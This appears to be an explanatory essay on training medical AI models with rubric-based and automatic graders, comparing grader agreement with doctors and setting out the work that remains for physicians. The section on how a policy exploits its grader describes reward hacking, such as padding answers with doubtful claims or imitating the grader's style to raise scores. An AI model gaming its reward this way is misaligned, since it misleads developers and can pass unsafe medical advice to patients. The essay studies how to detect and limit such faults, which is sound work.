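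The harm a bad rule does also depends on its weight in the score. In a rubric of 7 to 20 equal criteria, one bad criterion determines 5% to 14% of the score. A mistaken veto in ProMedical outweighs everything else in the answer. The flowchart's rules about order have nearly as much effect, because skipping one goal removes 90% of the next goal's value.

Shared rules are at least easy to inspect and repair. A doctor who spent five minutes on each of 119 principles would finish in about ten hours, so a project could afford to have ten doctors review them all. Nobody can review a reward model's parameters this way. Doctors should start with the vetoes and the principles that apply to the most questions. They can also test the rules by pairing a few hundred questions with answers they know to be dangerous, such as Draft D, and checking that the generated rubric fails each one.

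## Can automatic graders take the doctors' place?

The strongest evidence for training without doctors is ConRub-Med, the small model that Zhu and colleagues trained on 5,166 questions. No doctor scored its answers or corrected its rubrics, yet it reached 38.98 on HealthBench-Hard, where physicians wrote the criteria. ClinAlign's model of the same size was trained with 632 hours of physicians' work and reached 27.2 from a similar starting point. The comparison is loose, because the two projects used different questions and ConRub-Med trained for 483 steps while ClinAlign usually stopped within 20. Even so, a model can evidently do well on physicians' criteria without physicians' judgement during training.

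### Criteria that three models propose separately

For each question, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each independently write 20 to 30 criteria. A fourth model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, removes criteria that contain medical errors or contradict the reference answer, and groups those that mean the same thing. A criterion is kept only if all three models proposed it, which cuts the 60 to 90 proposed criteria to an average of 9.5. Every rubric then gets the same two additional criteria, one for factual correctness and one for appropriateness.

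The table shows what each part of the method contributed. The third column gives the average score on five other medical tests, all with fixed answers. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a word limit.

| Training signal | HealthBench-Hard | Five other medical tests | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 6.3 | 53.9 | 87.3 |
| Rubrics from GPT-5 Mini alone | 26.0 | 53.5 | 82.3 |
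| Rubrics that all three models support | 32.7 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| – with a penalty for wrong claims | 36.4 | 54.5 | 44.4 |
| – and a direct comparison of tied answers | 39.0 | 54.3 | 74.7 |

On HealthBench-Hard, the shared rubrics beat the best single model's rubrics by 6.7 points. On the other medical tests, the full method gained less than half a point over the untrained model. The small gain isn't surprising, since practice at writing long answers probably teaches few new medical facts, but it means that nearly all the medical improvement was in satisfying rubrics.

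The last column shows that the model's ability to follow instructions fell by almost half with the shared rubrics, and that the final version recovered only part of the loss. The rubrics dealt mostly with the content of answers, so the model could probably lose this ability without losing much reward.

The grader during training was Qwen3-32B, an open model whose own answers score only 9.5 on HealthBench-Hard. The model it graded scored 39.0 after training. A grader with a good list of criteria can therefore recognise good answers that it could not have written.

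Two medical experts checked the lists for 17 questions, comparing 136 shared criteria with 136 from single models without knowing which were which. Both judged 99.3% of the shared criteria clinically relevant, compared with about 86% of the others. But they rated only the criteria they were given, so the check can't show whether an important one was missing.

Requiring three votes makes such gaps more likely. If each model independently includes a common warning 95% of the time, all three include it in 86% of rubrics. For a rarer danger that each includes 60% of the time, the figure is only 22%. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and that three models can share the same mistake. They cite *RubricBench* (2026), which found a substantial gap between rubrics written by experts and by models. On HealthBench, Gunjal and colleagues found no such gap in the trained model's score when the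 rubric writer had a reference answer. Both findings can be true, because omitting a rare danger hardly affects an average score.

### Google's simulated consultations

ResidencyRL relies on automatic grading for a much harder task. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the 57,000 cases from 81 common reasons for seeing a doctor, and a separate call to a language model rejected or repaired the incoherent ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash played the patients and was also the starting point for the trained agent.

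Some patients withhold the fact that matters most. In one case, a woman with swollen lips says she takes "a blood pressure pill". She names the drug, lisinopril, only if the agent asks what it is called. Lisinopril is causing the swelling, so an agent that doesn't ask may treat her for an ordinary allergy.

The grader has the full case file, including the hidden fact and the correct diagnosis, so its job is far easier than that of a doctor with a real patient. Liévin and colleagues also split the marking into eight topics and graded each in a separate call to Gemini 3.1 Pro with only the relevant documents, so that a kind tone could not raise the mark for drug doses.

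The quality marks add up to at most 3 points. Management of the illness counts for a third of these points, diagnosis for two-ninths, and history-taking, communication, record-keeping and conversational style for a ninth each. The grader then subtracts 2 points for inventing part of the patient's history and 3 points, enough to cancel a perfect score, for a harmful action such as prescribing opioids to someone who is hiding an addiction.

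Clinicians preferred the trained agent in 87.6% of 97 comparisons, which is good evidence that it learned something useful from this reward. They judged its management plan safer in 42.3% of cases and less safe in 3.1%, with the rest tied. They saw no significant difference in invented facts.

The 97 cases also tested automatic grading. Where clinicians preferred the trained agent, its automatic scores were a median of 0.61 points higher than the original model's on a five-point scale. In the 12 cases where they did not, its scores were still 0.31 points higher. The scores therefore partly tracked the clinicians' preferences but favoured the trained agent, which Liévin and colleagues attribute to its training on similar scores. The test used rubrics written for each case, whereas the training reward came from 26 general scales, so the result is only indirect evidence for the grader used in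 training.

Doctors did a lot of work on ResidencyRL outside the training loop. Clinicians designed 299 test cases and played them through with a simulated patient. Oncologists wrote another 300 cancer cases, and separate groups of specialists set and reviewed the correct answers. Oncologists who read 100 of the resulting consultations noticed that the agent often asked several questions at once, which could overwhelm someone who has just learned they may have cancer.

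The agent also remained unreliable with difficult patients. After training, it still missed a critical question in 43.5% of 200 cases designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, down from 65.5%, and missed a warning sign in 31.5%, down from 45.5%. It underestimated the urgency in 4.5% of cases, up from 4.0%. These counts come from the automatic grader, so the true rates could be higher.

### How closely graders match doctors

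Philipp and colleagues made one of the fairest comparisons, using their German flashcard benchmark, MedQADE. They left out each of ten physicians in turn and measured how well that physician agreed with the majority of the other nine. The average kappa was 0.71. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of nine automatic graders, reached 0.69 against the majority of all ten. The second-best grader scored 0.62 and the worst 0.33, so the result supports using one grader on short answers but is weak evidence about graders in general.

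| What was judged | Grader and doctors | Doctors with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Philipp and colleagues: whether a short answer is correct | Kappa 0.33–0.69 | Kappa 0.71 |
| *MedHELM* (2025): quality of answers and clinical notes | ICC 0.47 | ICC 0.43 |
| Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*: how firmly a reply refers the patient to a doctor | Weighted kappa 0.42–0.71 | Weighted kappa 0.58–0.76 |
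| Zhao and colleagues: accuracy of answers on rare diseases | Correlation 0.51–0.76 | ICC 0.85 |

*MedHELM*, a set of medical tests, uses a jury of language models to grade open-ended answers. The jury appears to agree with clinicians better than clinicians agree with each other, but both figures are low. They measure the reliability of two raters' combined score, and for a single rater they correspond to correlations of only about 0.31 between the jury and clinicians and 0.27 among clinicians. The comparison also favours the jury because it is compared with the average of several clinicians' scores, which is steadier than one clinician's opinion. The analysis also puts every rater's scores on the same scale first, so the jury's agreement figure would not fall if it overrated every answer.

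Reis and colleagues had two doctors and GPT-4o rate 240 chatbot replies on a scale from 1 (no advice to see a doctor) to 5 (an urgent referral). For three of the four chatbots, GPT-4o's ratings matched the doctors' ratings less closely than the doctors' ratings matched each other. GPT-4o did worst on Grok-3's replies, which were by far the longest, averaging 785 words. Another version of GPT-4o did worse on all four chatbots, with kappas of 0.34 to 0.53, so developers need to recheck a grader after every update.

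Zhao and colleagues found that automatic graders' scores followed the specialists' more closely when the graders had a good reference answer. GPT-4 was the best grader, with a correlation of 0.76, but the reference answers were its own, which the specialists had rated highest. Its scores therefore partly reflected how far other models' answers differed from its own, a method that works only when GPT-4's answers are right.

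*MeditronFO* (2026), a project to build clinical language models, tested automatic graders on 576 pairs of answers where the physicians had unanimously preferred one answer. Excluding ties, the graders chose the same answer as the physicians 83% to 86% of the time, so they disagreed with them on about one pair in six or seven.

A single agreement figure can also hide a grader's weaknesses. *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared its reward model with clinicians on pairs of written explanations. Where both had a preference, they agreed on clarity in all 152 pairs and on organisation in 70 of 72, but on clinical accuracy in 147 of 205 (71.7%).

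Even 71.7% overstates how well the reward model judges clinical errors, the quality that matters most to a patient. Each pair compared an explanation from the original model with one from the model trained on this reward. Clinicians found fewer clinical errors in the trained model's explanation in 48.9% of pairs and more in 22.3%. Where they saw a difference, a rule that always picked the trained model would therefore have matched them about 69% of the time, so the reward model hardly improved on that rule.

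### Agreement with doctors is weaker evidence than it looks

Suppose a doctor and an automatic grader each judge 100 answers as safe or unsafe. The doctor is wrong about 18, and the grader is wrong about the same 18 plus 12 others. They agree on 88 answers, although the grader is right about only 70. A second doctor who also got 18 wrong, but whose mistakes were independent of the first doctor's, would agree with the first on about 70 answers. The grader has the higher agreement despite being less accurate than the second doctor, because it repeats the first doctor's mistakes.

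A grader that has learned from doctors' writing or labels is likely to make the same mistakes they do. If hurried doctors tend to miss the dangerous sentence in Draft D, a reward model trained on their choices will probably miss it too, which will raise its agreement with them.

Graders also seem to make the same mistakes as each other. When Philipp and colleagues searched for the best panel of graders, a majority vote of five raised kappa by just 0.001 over Gemini 3 Flash alone. Five graders with independent errors should have gained more, though the other four were also weaker on their own.

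Agreement with doctors is a poor test of an automatic grader where the doctors barely agree with each other. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), expert raters had intraclass correlations (ICCs) of 0.40 to 0.58 on graded qualities such as history-taking, but only 0.02 to 0.33 on yes-or-no safety items. Part of the reason is that nearly every consultation passed some of the safety items, which lowers an ICC just as it lowers kappa. Even so, if a grader matched these experts as well as they matched each other, that would be almost no evidence that it could detect unsafe advice.

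### How a policy exploits its grader

Agreement studies use a fixed set of answers, but during training the policy's answers keep changing in ways that raise its score. Suppose a grader badly overrates 5% of answers, at random. In a group of eight answers, there is a 34% chance that at least one is overrated. That answer probably gets the top score, and GRPO then pushes the policy toward answers like it. If the overrated answers have something in common, such as a confident tone, the policy will learn to produce it.

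This is reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score by exploiting a fault in the grader instead of giving better answers. ConRub-Med's experiments include a likely example. With binary scoring, a met criterion earns a point, and a wrong claim scores the same as saying nothing. A claim with probability p of being right earns p points on average and leaving it out earns 0, so the policy scores best by mentioning everything, however doubtful.

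With a one-point penalty for wrong claims, mentioning something earns

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

which is positive only if the policy is more likely right than wrong. That is still a low standard for medical advice. If a wrong claim cost k points, guessing would pay only when p was above k/(1 + k), so a penalty of 9 points would require 90% confidence. Choosing k means deciding how much harm a false statement does compared with an omission, which is a medical judgement.

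The runs with binary scoring reached training rewards of 0.78 to 0.80, compared with about 0.75 when wrong claims lost points. This difference is weak evidence because the scales differ. An answer that gets 80% of its criteria right, omits 15% and gets 5% wrong scores 0.80 with binary scoring and 0.75 when wrong claims lose points. Test results and answer length are better evidence. With the same rubrics, binary scoring led to a lower average on the six medical tests (49.3 against 51.5) and to longer answers near the end of training (5,223 tokens against 4,738). Zhu and colleagues suspect that the extra length included unsupported claims. However, half of the difference in the average came from a single test, and each method had only one training run.

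Penalties don't help when the grader misses the error. One training question asked for the radiation dose rate one foot from a neutron source, and a criterion gave the correct value, 2.14 millirem an hour. One answer reached that value. Another confused seconds with hours, multiplied by 3,600 and gave 7,690. The grader marked both answers as meeting all seven criteria. When the same model later compared the two answers side by side, it chose the correct one in either order.

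### Graders that favour their own answers and never abstain

Philipp and colleagues also tested whether graders favour their own answers or those of related models. Four of five graders passed their own answers more often than graders from other model families passed those answers, by 8 to 16 percentage points. In five of six comparisons, graders also passed answers from another model in their family more often than outside graders did, by 4 to 12 points. The exceptions were Qwen3-4B, which was stricter with its own answers, and one Gemini model, which was stricter with another Gemini model's answers.

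ConRub-Med and ResidencyRL both used graders from the same model family as the policy. GRPO limits the harm from this, because a bonus that the grader gives to every answer in a group cancels out. The bonus does not cancel if the grader gives higher scores to answers that resemble its own style, and the policy can then increase its reward by imitating the grader. Both kinds of bias also distort tests that compare models from different developers, and preference pairs whose two answers come from different models.

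The order of the answers can also affect the verdict. In ConRub-Med's 3,388 comparisons of tied answers, the judge changed its verdict 314 times when their order was reversed. Zhu and colleagues discarded the inconsistent verdicts, which removes the bias but requires two calls per comparison.

Automatic graders rarely abstain from giving a verdict. The physicians in MedQADE abstained more often as questions became harder, but Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two graders closest to them, never abstained in 19,000 verdicts each. Five other graders abstained in at most about 0.5% of cases. The two smallest models abstained more often, but their rate barely rose with difficulty.

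A developer who wants to send uncertain cases to doctors therefore can't rely on the grader to select them. One alternative is to grade each answer twice, with the criteria or answers in a different order the second time, and send doctors the answers whose verdict changes. This finds unstable verdicts, but it misses answers that the grader gets wrong both times.

### When the model's answers are better than the doctor's

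The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* describes how OpenAI used HealthBench in 2025 to compare doctors' answers with those of its models. Answers that doctors wrote unaided scored lowest. Doctors could improve the answers of models available in September 2024. By April 2025, o3 and GPT-4.1 were outscoring doctors, and OpenAI found that physicians who edited the newer models' answers no longer raised the scores.

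The test suited the models. Doctors don't normally write long chat replies, as OpenAI acknowledged, and a short reply that a doctor would consider sufficient may meet few of the items on a long rubric. GPT-4.1 also graded the answers, including its own. The result is strong evidence that doctors were no longer raising scores on this rubric, but weaker evidence that they had nothing medical to add.

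Models have since beaten people on other tasks. The AI audiologist outperformed human audiologists on simulated cases in a blinded evaluation. Lin and colleagues' best small model answered 32.4% of hard psychiatric questions correctly, slightly more than the 30.9% for 300 senior medical students, who are not yet doctors. Neither study repeated OpenAI's editing experiment or tested whether doctors' feedback still improves a stronger model.

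ClinAlign comes closer to testing that. Its rubrics were drafted by GPT-5.1, which is newer than o3, yet a small model scored about four points higher on HealthBench with physicians' corrections to those rubrics than without them. The gain is uncertain, but it suggests that doctors may still improve the grading criteria after they have stopped improving the answers. ResidencyRL's clinicians also had clear preferences between two strong agents, whether or not they could have conducted the consultations better themselves.

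Judging an answer is often easier than writing one, both for doctors and for Qwen3-32B. A doctor may not think to ask about lisinopril but can see at once why the question was good. This advantage shrinks when the doctor is comparing two excellent answers that differ in a detail he or she would have to look up.

Preference labels then become a poor use of money. By the earlier formula, a label from a doctor who picks the better answer 82% of the time is worth 0.41 of a perfect one. If better models make the choice so hard that the doctor is right only 60% of the time, the label is worth 0.04, and the developer needs ten times as many. Doctors would achieve more in the same hours if they had references and time to investigate a few answers properly, or if they did something other than choose between answers.

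### The work that remains for doctors

Somebody has to decide what counts as a good answer. For Lin and colleagues, five psychiatrists defined three qualities and the kinds of clinical error to look for. The reward model then learned to apply their scheme from 18,569 questions and answers drawn from psychiatry articles, and no psychiatrist scored answers during the policy's training. ResidencyRL's weights reflect similar decisions, such as counting management three times as much as communication. A more capable model can predict what doctors would choose, but patients and doctors have good reason to want a say in the choice.

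Doctors can also measure how often the grader is wrong by scoring samples of the policy's newest answers. If the grader errs on 10% of answers, a random sample of 400 is enough to estimate that rate to within about 3 percentage points, and scoring it takes 33 hours at five minutes per answer. The doctors shouldn't see the grader's marks until they have given their own. A second sample, restricted to answers the grader gave full marks, would show which faults the policy has learned that the grader misses.

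Random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare harms. If a mistake occurs in one answer in a thousand, doctors would have to read about 3,000 answers, which takes 250 hours, to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and they would also have to recognise it. It makes more sense for specialists to write cases around dangers they know from practice, as ResidencyRL's oncologists did for cancer, and to investigate reports of harm from use. Each danger they find can become a permanent test for both the policy and the grader.

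The most valuable check would compare the grader's marks with what happens to patients. Liévin and colleagues note that they had no long-term outcomes to confirm their grader's marks for the quality of treatment plans. In the stomach ache example, the outcome that matters is whether a patient with appendicitis reached hospital in time, and a doctor has to work out from the records whether the advice made a difference.

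Such evidence takes far too long to collect to be used as a reward for every answer. Suppose 2% of patients who follow one model's advice come to serious harm, compared with 1% for another. A trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But one such trial could show whether the answers a grader scores highly also keep patients safe, which agreement between graders and doctors cannot establish.
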